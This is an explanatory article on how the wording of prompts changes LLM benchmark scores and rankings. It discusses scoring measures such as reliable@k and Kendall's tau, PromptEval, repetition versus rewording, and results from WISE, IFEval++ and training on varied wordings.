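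A judge's sensitivity to wording can also change which model wins. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini compare four models of similar ability using 100 versions of a judging prompt. The ranking changed in 36% of the versions. Models that grade robots from video also have this problem. In an example from *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a robot's attempt to put a radish in a bowl received 1 out of 5 under one description of the goal and 5 under another.

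The judge's instruction should be identical for every prompt variant. An unlucky choice of instruction may then raise or lower all the scores, but it is less likely to create differences between them. The judge often also sees the user's prompt, which differs between variants. A tester can avoid this by showing the judge the intent specification instead, so that only the response changes.

### Turning marks into scores

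Suppose three models each summarize ten reports, once with each of the four wordings of the 100-word request. The table shows how many summaries passed. Its last column counts the reports for which all four summaries passed, which can't be worked out from the other columns.

| Model | Direct ("Summarize...") | Polite ("Could you...") | Labeled ("Task: ...") | Casual ("need a summary...") | Passed in all four |
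|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Model X does badly with the casual wording. Model Y fails on two reports in each wording, but different ones each time. Model Z fails on the same three reports in every wording, plus one more in the casual wording.

A tester could summarize these results with any of four scores:

- The mean is the average over the wordings. It estimates how often the model would succeed if all four wordings were equally common.
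- The worst form is the score on the model's worst wording. It shows how badly the model does for people who happen to phrase the request that way.
- The wording gap is the best score minus the worst. It shows how much a tester could change the result by picking a different wording.
- reliable@4 is the share of reports for which the model passes with all four wordings. It shows how many of the tasks a user could phrase in any of these ways and still get a good summary.

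| Score | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 85% | 80% | 67.5% |
| Worst form | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Wording gap | 50 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| reliable@4 | 50% | 20% | 60% |

X has the highest mean, Y has the highest score on its worst form, and Z has the highest reliable@4, so a company could truthfully advertise any of the three as the best model. Y's wording gap is zero, yet changing the wording changes the outcome for eight of the ten reports, which illustrates ProSA's point that steady averages can hide the effect of wording.

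Dong and colleagues introduced this score as reliable@k, where k is the number of related prompts. It can't be higher than the score on the worst wording, because an item that passes every wording also passes that one.

Comparing rankings requires a different measure, such as Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. The direct, polite and labeled wordings all rank the models X, Y, Z, so τ between any two of them is 1. The casual wording ranks them Y, Z, X. It keeps the order of Y and Z but reverses the other two pairs, so τ between it and any other wording is 1/3 - 2/3, or -1/3.

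Four wordings make six comparisons, three with a τ of 1 and three with a τ of -1/3, so the average is 1/3. The share of reversed pairs is easier to interpret. The six comparisons involve 18 model pairs, and 6 of them reverse, so the share is also 1/3. When there are no ties, τ equals 1 minus twice the share of reversed pairs. Both measures show how much the ranking of models depends on wording, but neither measures how well the models perform.

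In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the average τ between rankings under different wordings of the judge's instruction ranged from 1.00 on one dialogue task to 0.18 on judging the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2, a reading test. On SQuAD v2, GPT-4o ranked from first to third depending on the wording. With only four models, reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, so low values are more likely when the models are close in ability.

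The number of wordings also affects the scores. Adding a fifth wording to the example could lower a model's worst-form score or reliable score, or widen its gap, but it could never raise those scores or narrow the gap. The mean could move either way. Testers therefore shouldn't compare reliable@4 with reliable@10, or compare gaps from sets of different sizes.

Averaging scores over many kinds of task can hide the effect of wording. Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. Each model's average score over all 57 subjects varied fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points for most models. Some of that difference is expected because a single subject has fewer questions, so chance differences cancel out less. But someone choosing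 a model to answer legal questions would care about the gap between templates in law.

Polo and colleagues found no template that performed best for every model, and the templates that worked well for one model generally didn't work well for the others.

### Common wordings and worst cases

The mean in the example, like an average over a grid of generated prompts, gives rare and common wordings the same weight. If 5% of users write casually and the other three wordings are equally common, Model X passes about 94% of requests. If 70% write casually, it passes 64%. Model Y passes 80% in both cases. X has the higher average pass rate when casual requests make up less than about 36% of the total.

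A tester who has records of real requests can use them to set the weights. A weighted mean is a good estimate of how often users will be satisfied, but it can hide a failure that always affects the same people. If the casual wording were a dialect that 5% of users speak, X would still score 94% overall while failing half of that group's requests. In that case, the tester should also report each group's score.

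The worst form's score is more useful when a single failure would be serious or when users can't easily try again. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarize patients' allergies would want to know about any wording that makes the model omit some, however rare. But this score depends on a single wording, so one flawed variant can determine it. If the casual prompt had accidentally dropped the word limit, X's score of 50% would reflect the tester's mistake.

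Quantiles are a compromise between the mean and the worst form. If 100 wordings are ranked by score, about five score at or below the 5% quantile. Polo and colleagues suggest using this quantile for consumer products, whose users may not know how to write a good prompt, the median for typical performance, and the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve. One flawed variant affects the 5% quantile less than it affects the minimum. However, the 5% refers to wordings in the test, which could represent far more or less than 5% of the requests people send.

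### Estimating scores from fewer responses

Testing many wordings requires many responses. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running all of them with 100 templates takes about 1.4 million responses. Polo and colleagues developed PromptEval, which estimates the scores from a small fraction of those responses.

The tester first collects responses to a sample of template and question pairs, chosen so that each template and each question comes up about equally often. PromptEval then fits a statistical model from educational testing to the results. In its simplest version, each template i has a number θᵢ for how much it helps the model, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is:

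P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^-(θᵢ - βⱼ))

If a template has a θ of 1.5, the tested model has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 2.5. PromptEval uses these chances to estimate results for the template-question pairs that the tester didn't run, then averages the real and estimated results for each template. The tester can then find the median or any other quantile of these averages.

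This works because results for one template provide information about the others. If the model answers a question wrongly with several templates, the question is probably hard with the rest. More advanced versions also use the text of the templates, so similar templates get similar estimates.

On MMLU, Polo and colleagues got accurate estimates for 100 templates from roughly 28,000 responses, about as many as two ordinary runs of the benchmark. PromptEval did much better than averaging the few responses available for each template. It estimated the median well from as few as 200 responses per task, but extreme quantiles usually needed more, so the savings are smallest for testers who are most interested in the worst cases.

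The simple model also assumes that a template makes every question easier or harder by the same amount on the scale of θ and β. That assumption would fit Model Y poorly, because each wording makes it fail on different reports. PromptEval estimates each template's average score, not which questions a model gets right with every template, so it isn't a substitute for measuring reliable@k.

### Comparing rewording with repetition

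GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original IFEval prompts in the test by Dong and colleagues. When they added nine related prompts to each original, GPT-5 passed all ten for 78.4% of the items. At least part of this 17.5-point drop would be expected even if wording had no effect, because the model had ten chances to fail on each item instead of one.

If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten with probability 0.959¹⁰, or 65.8%. The reported score is 12.6 points higher, so the failures must be clustered, with some items failing repeatedly and most never failing. If the average pass rate over the ten prompts was also 95.9%, items that failed at least once failed 1.9 times on average, compared with 1.2 times if the failures were independent. If the added prompts were harder than the originals, as seems likely, the clustering must be even stronger.

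Clustered failures are usually caused by something the prompts for an item have in common, such as a requirement that is hard for the model to meet or a faulty checker. If failures clustered completely, the same 4.1% of items would fail every time and the score on ten prompts would still be 95.9%. Model Z comes close to this pattern, since it fails on the same three reports in every wording.

A large fall doesn't prove that wording matters either. A model could pass three-quarters of the items every time and each of the rest on 84% of runs, regardless of wording. It would score 96% on one prompt and 79% on ten, almost exactly the same as GPT-5, but its fall would be due entirely to sampling noise.

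To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to run the identical prompt the same number of times. Dong and colleagues did this for four open models. The table compares the results with the score each model would get on ten prompts if its failures were independent.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Ten prompts, if failures were independent | Original prompt, all ten runs | Ten related prompts (reliable@10) |
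|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 43.9% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 26.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 20.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 4.3% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repetition alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.6 points, and switching to ten related prompts lowered it by 28.8. The 12.2-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The repeated runs used a temperature of 1 and the related prompts used greedy decoding, so the two results contain different amounts of noise. Also, only three of the nine added prompts are pure rewordings, while the others add a requirement or change the task. Dong and colleagues don't report repeated runs for GPT-5, so we can't tell how much of its drop comes from wording.

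Using greedy decoding for everything wouldn't fully solve the problem. If a model is almost equally likely to write a 98-word summary and a 104-word one, any small change to the prompt can switch it from one to the other. Greedy decoding would make one wording look consistently better, even though the model is close to the word limit with both. It is better to run each wording several times at the temperature users will get.

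The tester can then compare how often responses get the same mark within a wording and between wordings, as *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* does. Suppose a model passes with probability p in one wording and q in another. The average agreement within a wording minus the agreement between wordings works out to:

(p - q)²

For example, in the summary test at the start, the model passed all ten runs with one wording and four of ten with another. If p is 1 and q is 0.4, two runs of the first wording always agree and two runs of the second agree 52% of the time, for an average of 76%. Runs of different wordings agree 40% of the time. The difference is 36 points, or 0.6². If wording has no effect, the difference is zero, no matter how much the model's results vary from run to run.

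Noise can still hide an effect by bringing p and q closer together. A model that passes 90% of the time with one wording and 10% with the other loses 64 points of agreement. If a higher temperature changes those rates to 60% and 40%, it loses only 4 points.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found this pattern in their judges. On coherence, Llama3-8B's judgments always agreed when they repeated an instruction, and rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 33.2 points. For one of the DeepSeek judges, rewording lowered agreement by only 0.2 points, but its judgments agreed just 63% of the time under repetition, which left little agreement to lose. The team therefore excluded a judge's results on any task where its agreement under repetition was below 90%. Including them would have reduced the average loss on coherence from 18.1 points to 15.8.

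The software around a model can add noise too. When the team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though Haiku hadn't become more stable. A tester should measure both rewording and repetition in the setup that people will use.

It is hard to predict whether sampling noise or wording will matter more. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in the originality of responses, while repeated sampling explained 10.6%. For fluency, meaning the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4.2% and sampling 33.7%. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered the agreement between identical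 runs to a kappa of 0.39, about the same as the average agreement between different wordings at a temperature near zero.

Noise also inflates the wording gap, because the gap compares the highest-scoring wording with the lowest-scoring one. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each prompt and the tester uses 100 items, noise alone produces an average gap of about 6 points with four wordings and 9 points with ten. To check whether an observed gap is larger than noise would produce, the tester can shuffle the wording labels among the responses to each item and recalculate the gap. Repeating this many times gives the range of gaps that noise could produce. If a quarter of the shuffles produce a gap of 20 points or more, an observed gap of 20 points is weak evidence that wording matters.

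Messing notes that averaging over more items, wordings and repeated runs reduces the error that each of them adds to a score. More data doesn't reduce the error from the choice of scoring method or temperature, because every response in the test shares that choice. If a wording gap might depend on the judge, the tester has to score the responses again with a different judge and report both results.

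## What changes of wording do to instruction-following scores

A program can check a word count or a required phrase by the same rule in every response, so such requirements are well suited to measuring the effect of wording. Two benchmarks measure this effect on a large scale. WISE states one requirement in several ways and changes nothing else. IFEval++ adds nine related prompts to each prompt in IFEval, but only three of them keep the user's intent.

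### One word count in twelve wordings

Zhan and colleagues built WISE from 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system. Each response must be exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words long, depending on the request. The checker splits the whole response at spaces and counts the pieces, so an opening like "Here's the answer" counts toward the total. The team ran each wording three times per request on 13 models.

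Two of the models, both from Google's Gemini family, nearly always failed because their responses were too short, however the prompt was worded. The team couldn't rule out that its software had failed to capture the full responses, so the main results cover the other 11 models. The table shows the first six wordings, using a target of eight words as the example.

| Wording | Exactly the right count | Average distance from the target |
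|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly 8 words." | 49.5% | 0.71 words |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than 8 words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than 8 words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than 8." | 28.9% | 2.96 |

Neither negative phrasing nor the word "avoid" is enough to explain the 21-point wording gap. "Do not fail to" scores as well as the plain instruction, and one of the two "avoid" wordings scores only 2.6 points below it, a difference that could be chance.

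Zhan and colleagues then tested two longer wordings without negative phrasing on the nine models they could run with matching settings. The table gives the average score and the scores for four of the models.

| Model | "Answer using exactly 8 words." | "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly 8 words." | "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8." | "Avoid using any number of words other than 8." |
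|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | 54.9% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 33.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 34.7% | 21.7% | 5.0% |

The third wording is ordinary English, yet it lowers scores by 18 points on average. It is probably better evidence that wording matters than any of the "avoid" forms, since no reader could take it as a mere preference. Which wording is hard also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.8 does best with the "avoid" wording on which Claude Haiku 4.5 fails almost completely. It loses more than half its score on the third wording, which makes no real difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6's score.

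The team describes the second wording as a test of length and the third as a test of placing the number later. But the number is the tenth word of the second wording and the twelfth of the third, so its position can't easily account for the 11.5-point difference between their scores.

### Whether the wordings ask for the same thing

A third experiment tested the plain wording and one "avoid" wording again, along with four others. Five people judged whether each wording required exactly the stated number of words. Each person judged every wording once for each of the four targets, for a total of 20 judgments per wording.

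| Wording | Exactly the right count | Judged to require exactly that number |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly 8 words." | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| "Your answer should have no length other than 8 words." | 36.9% | 20 of 20 |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of 8 words." | 34.0% | 19 of 20 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than 8." | 27.9% | 18 of 20 |
| "Avoid an answer with a word count different from 8." | 25.2% | 18 of 20 |
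| "Use no word count except 8." | 18.7% | 18 of 20 |

The second row is the clearest result. All five raters always read its wording as an exact requirement, yet it lowered the models' score by 12.2 points. That was the smallest drop among the five alternative wordings. The other four each drew one or two dissenting judgments, but that much ambiguity explains little of their larger drops. If models had misread the last wording as often as the raters did, the score would have fallen from 49% to about 44%, not to 19%.

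The raters didn't judge the other six wordings, including the two without negative phrasing, although the meaning of most of the six is hard to dispute. The question they were asked also suggested the intended reading. Someone who had to write an answer to "Use no word count except 8" might hesitate more than someone asked whether it means exactly eight words. Zhan and colleagues could have tested this by having people write the answers.

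Across the three experiments, the four wordings that contain the phrase "exactly 8 words" had average scores between 47% and 55%, while the eight without it averaged between 19% and 41%. This could mean that the models learned to react to a familiar phrase, or that they respond to intent and this phrase states the requirement most clearly. WISE can't separate these explanations, but a tester could add a wording like "Use 8 words, no more and no fewer", which is equally clear and lacks the phrase. Some individual models don't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 67% with "Never use more or fewer than 8 words" and 58% with the plain instruction.

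### Reversed rankings and test settings

The 11 models form 55 pairs. Switching from the plain wording to "Use no word count except 8" left one pair tied and reversed the ranking of 13 of the other 54, or 24.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 80.7% to 24.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place with 41.7%. The other four wordings reversed between 7.4% and 18.5% of pairs.

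Some pairs of models would change order even if the wording stayed the same. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording on all 11 models in two experiments, and 5 of the 55 pairs changed order between them. That is 9%, slightly more than the 7.4% for "Avoid exceeding or falling short of 8 words". The worst wording clearly reorders the models, but the mildest changes their order no more than repeating the experiment does.

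Even with the plain wording, scores sometimes varied between experiments. DeepSeek Chat scored 36% and 34% in two experiments and 49% in the other. The team requested this model by a general name rather than a dated version, so the provider may have changed it between experiments. It is therefore safer to compare scores within one experiment than across several.

The team also capped responses at 120 tokens. This hardly affects the word counts, because a 12-word answer fits easily and a response long enough to reach the cap has already failed. It matters more that the team turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning, the text a model can write to itself before answering. A model that drafts a sentence and counts its words first would probably do better with every wording, so GPT-5.5's scores don't show what it can do with reasoning on.

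### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Six models also took three tests with other requirements, each in a plain, a "do not" and an "avoid" version.

| Requirement | Plain | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return only JSON with the requested fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The keyword result has the largest gap in the table and the weakest support. Nearly all the added failures came from responses that left the keyword out. Across the six models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of such responses rose from 23% with the plain wording to 59% with "avoid". Leaving the keyword out would be correct if the instruction said to avoid using it more than once, but a mistake if it said to avoid using it any number of times other than once. Zhan and colleagues don't print the keyword wordings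 in the paper, and their raters didn't judge them, so readers have to check the released data to see whether the wordings are equivalent.

Claude Haiku 4.5 used the keyword correctly about 78% of the time with every version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 88% and 91% of the time, so both evidently treated all three versions as requiring the keyword. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 70% to 9%. Haiku's rate held steady even though "avoid" had severely hurt its performance on word counts, which suggests that the problem there came less from the word itself than from the rest of the sentence.

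The range of 8 to 12 words is easier to meet, so wording has less effect. The drop for "do not" could be due to chance. A model can also pass this test without trying to, since "Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system" happens to have nine words.

JSON is a format for structured data that programs can read. "Avoid" did best on the JSON requirement, which the team takes as evidence that the direction of a wording effect depends on the requirement. That conclusion depends on one model, GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%, while the average of the other five fell from 14.3% to 13.7%. Most failures occurred because the response as a whole wasn't valid JSON. In the published examples, the model had put a correct JSON object inside the formatting marks that chat programs use to display code. A program would reject that response, but a person reading it in a chat window wouldn't notice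 anything wrong.

### Rewording, distraction and changed requirements in IFEval++

Dong and colleagues began with a small experiment on length limits. They took 48 IFEval prompts and gave each one 76 limits, from 50 to 800 words, stated as "at least", "at most" or "around". Qwen3-8B's success rate rose and fell sharply as the number changed, and moving from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts. The second limit is no harder to meet, since any response that satisfies the first also satisfies it, but the change led the model to write a different response.

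For the full benchmark, a language model wrote nine new prompts for each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three of each of three kinds. One of the original prompts is for a blog post about sleeping well "with at least 400 words".

- Rephrasing: the prompt asks for a "blog-style article" on the same subject and adds that the post "should be at least 400 words long".
- Distractor: the original prompt plus a request for plain text with one blank line between paragraphs. The checker ignores this addition and marks only the original requirement.
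- Reconfiguration: the limit becomes "around 450 words", and the checker changes to match. If a requirement has no setting to adjust, such as a response in JSON, the task changes instead.

Only rephrasing keeps the user's intent the same. A distractor adds something the user wants, and reconfiguring the prompt changes the request. A drop in reliable@10, which requires a model to pass all ten prompts, therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

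The team tested 46 models with greedy decoding. For five of them, the table shows how often the model passed the original prompt, the original plus the three added prompts of a single kind, and all ten prompts.

| Model | Original | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
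| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 79.5% | 72.8% | 69.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Of the three kinds of change, rephrasing lowers scores the least for each of these models. GPT-5's score drops 5.5 points with the three rephrasings and 17.5 points with the full set. With only one added prompt of each kind, GPT-5 scored almost the same on all three, from 93.0% to 93.7%, so the advantage of rephrasing is small for the best model and appears only with more prompts.

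Even the 5.5-point drop may not all come from wording, since extra prompts give a model more chances to fail and Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs of GPT-5 for comparison. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell 6.5 points over ten runs of the same prompt, about twice as much as it fell with three rephrasings. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs used random sampling and there were more of them, but it gives little reason to think that rephrasing alone lowers that model's score much.

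Flawed prompts are another possible cause. The team used GPT-5-mini to check whether each new prompt matched the code that would mark the response. After the team refined its instructions, this validity checker caught 898 of 900 prompts with deliberately inserted errors, then 2,997 of 3,000 new ones. It also flagged some of IFEval's own prompts. Many of these were flawed or ambiguous, so the team corrected them before testing.

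Those detection rates are excellent, but an error inserted on purpose may be easier to spot than one introduced by accident during rewriting. The team also monitored the prompts by hand but did not document the results. Even a low flaw rate would matter. If a random 2.2% of the added prompts were impossible to pass, a model that passed 95.9% of the originals and every sound addition would pass all ten prompts in about 78.5% of cases, almost exactly GPT-5's score. A 2% flaw rate among the rephrasings would likewise lower the score to about 90%.

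The team replies that most items must be valid because GPT-5 passed them, and no model could satisfy an impossible prompt. That is correct, but up to 21.6% of items could still be flawed. Such flaws can't explain the differences between models, because every model received the same prompts. On the same rephrasings, Qwen3-0.6B's score fell by 16.6 points and GPT-5's fell by 5.5.

Rankings also changed, with Gemma-3-27B placing 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten wordings. Llama-3.3-70B, the best open model, passed all ten on 71.0% of items, compared with 57.1% for its predecessor of the same size, Llama-3.1-70B, so training matters as well as size.

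### Failing to understand, to carry out or to pass the checker

A failing mark can have three causes. The model may not have recognized the requirement, it may have recognized it but failed to carry it out, or it may have written a good response that the checker rejected.

Hua and colleagues found that the third cause accounted for much of the reported sensitivity on question-answering benchmarks. It can't explain WISE's word counts, which don't depend on a judge's discretion. Stock openings that might push a good answer over the limit occurred in fewer than 0.4% of responses in the experiment with the most "avoid" wordings. The two findings are compatible because Hua and colleagues changed the text around a question, while Zhan and colleagues changed the wording of the requirement itself.

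Checking by code doesn't always show whether wording affected compliance, however. WISE's JSON failures come largely from how models packaged the JSON, and a more lenient checker might have removed most of them. IFEval++ uses IFEval's strict marking, which fails a required closing line if the model puts it in bold. If some rephrasings led models to use more formatting, the resulting failures would look like an effect of wording on compliance. Reporting the loose score as well would have helped to rule this out.

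The responses help to separate the other two causes. With a target of five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the plain wording with "Jupiter is the largest planet." For one of the "avoid" wordings it wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet here." The unnecessary "here" looks like padding added to reach the target, with a miscount. DeepSeek Chat answered "Use no word count except 5" with "Jupiter", which looks more like the result of dropping the count or never applying it. With that wording, 9.3% of responses had two words or fewer, compared with 0.5% for the plain wording.

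The average errors fit this division. "Do not use more or fewer than" lowers the score by 10 points, but the average distance from the target only grows from 0.7 words to 1.0, so most of the added failures must be near misses. The worst "avoid" wording in the same experiment raises the average distance to almost three words, which suggests that many responses weren't attempts to hit the target. Neither pattern proves what happened inside the model, since Kwon's probes suggested that a model can represent what a user wants and still not act on it.

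Dong and colleagues suggest that rephrasing tests whether a model understands an instruction, while the other two kinds of prompt also make the instruction harder to carry out. But WISE's near misses show that rephrasing can also interfere with carrying it out. Another of the team's experiments suggests that models often understand instructions they fail to follow. The team sampled several responses to each of the ten prompts at temperature 1, and passed an item if every prompt had at least one response that met the requirements. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.3-70B's ordinary score, and results kept improving up to about 12 samples. The smaller models could evidently produce a compliant response to most of the wordings, but not reliably on the first try. Some of the gain is luck, since extra tries also help a model that ignores the requirement.

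The same team tested whether a model is more likely to comply with a familiar prompt, using perplexity as the measure of familiarity. They checked how well perplexity separated 600 prompts that a model had followed from 600 that it hadn't. Perplexity did little or no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.497 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for Qwen2.5-7B. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt did much better, with an AUC of about 0.76 for both models.

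This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that models only respond to familiar phrasing, but it doesn't refute a narrower version. The perplexity of a whole prompt depends on its topic as well as its phrasing, and a single phrase like "exactly 8 words" barely affects it. The probe may also have detected how hard the requirement was rather than how it was worded.

The team varied how much four models reasoned before answering. More reasoning generally raised the score on all ten prompts, most clearly for GPT-5-mini, although Qwen3-32B got worse. The team read the reasoning and reports that models use it to work out what the user wants.

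### Evidence from the newest models

The newest models tested in WISE date from April and May 2026, and the newest in IFEval++ is GPT-5. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a different kind of test that Google researchers published in November, includes the leading models of late 2026. Its 544 prompts are easy for people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front are not steaming.

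*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of prompts, each containing an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer correctly over repeated runs and on all the prompts in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this measure, at 92.4%.

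That fall is weak evidence about the effect of wording. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The consistency score combines repeated runs with variations, and a variation that changes the objects is a different question. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the set favors questions that models sometimes get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam is good evidence that the newest models still sometimes fail easy requests, but it can't show whether rephrasing the same request causes the failure.

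*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separately measures how much a model's choices vary over repeated runs of one prompt and how much the results vary when the tester changes irrelevant details. Kelly and colleagues could report the same distinction by giving repeats of the original question their own score.

Models can be very stable on other kinds of task. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can stand in for people in surveys. People gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and eight other models 100%. Perfect agreement is a fault here, because the models are supposed to vary as people do. The results also suggest that keeping an opinion consistent across wordings is much easier for a model than hitting an exact word count, where one extra word turns a pass into a fail.

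### Training on known requirements and known wordings

A model can do well on a wording test because it responds to the user's intent, or because its training covered the test's requirements or wordings. Checking whether training covered the requirements takes a different method from checking whether it covered the wordings.

IFBench tests for familiarity with requirements. Dong and colleagues class its 300 prompts as a test of breadth because it doesn't compare related prompts. IFEval++ does compare them, but it covers only IFEval's types of requirement, so it can't show whether a model copes with new ones. A model might follow "at most 100 words" however it is phrased because its training included thousands of word limits, then fail when a user asks for a response with two statements for every question. A tester could combine the two methods by writing each IFBench requirement in several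 wordings. If scores varied with wording much more than they do on IFEval's requirements, that would suggest that the stability on IFEval comes from practice.

Dong and colleagues found that training on prompts like those in the test raised one model's score. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had passed all ten prompts for 34.8% of items, separately on two datasets. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, lowered the score slightly. The other dataset paired new prompts, derived from IFEval in the same way as the test, with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that met the requirements. Training on it raised the score above 45% within about 200 steps.

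The team removed training prompts that exactly matched a test prompt, but prompts that differed by a few words could remain, and the two sets shared the same original tasks and requirements. The gain could therefore come from learning the tasks, the requirements or the rewriting model's style of phrasing. To find out whether the model had become less sensitive to wording in general, the team would have had to test it on tasks from another source, worded by people or a different model.

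Companies train on varied wordings too. In *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity*, Nathawani describes how NVIDIA does this for its Nemotron models. In internal tests of early versions, changing the phrasing shifted accuracy on science and mathematics questions by up to 15 points. One model scored 82% with "Select the best answer", 78% with "Choose the correct option" and 74% with "Which of the following is true?"

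Part of that variation comes from how answers are scored. Nathawani explains that a model may solve the problem but put the answer in the wrong format, so the scoring software misses it. That is a real failure if another program has to read the answer, but it doesn't mean the model misunderstood the question.

The remedy builds prompts from combinations, much as testers do. A language model writes instructions to go with a multiple-choice question, using a randomly chosen sentence type, tone, strictness, length, subject area and order of parts, which allow 3,240 combinations. The instructions also vary the answer format, starting from ten templates. The same model then judges the results, and 15% to 20% fail at least one check. When the company assembles its training data, a quarter of the multiple-choice questions get one standard wording and the rest get a random wording from a pool of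 about 1,000.

Nathawani reports that this ratio worked best in internal testing, but gives no scores before and after training. The standard wording also appears more than 300 times as often as any single alternative, so a benchmark that uses it may still overstate how well the model follows instructions.

The account doesn't mention rewriting the stored answers to match the new format instructions. If a prompt asked for the answer letter in double brackets but the stored answer still put it in a box, the model would learn to ignore the format instruction. It would then appear more consistent across wordings because it had become less sensitive to intent.

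A test could easily miss the limits of such training. Many test makers use a language model to vary tone, length and sentence type, as NVIDIA does, so their variants may closely resemble the training prompts. A model can become stable across the wordings that one generator tends to write and still fail on "100 words max".

Testers can check for this by using kinds of variation that the training didn't include. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) divides its changes into social tone, surface noise such as irregular spacing, and restructuring, such as turning a question into a command. The three kinds were chosen so that stability under one wouldn't imply stability under another. For a model trained on changes of tone, results on spacing errors and restructured requests are more informative than results on more changes of tone. Wordings that people wrote without seeing the generator's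 output would be an even harder test.
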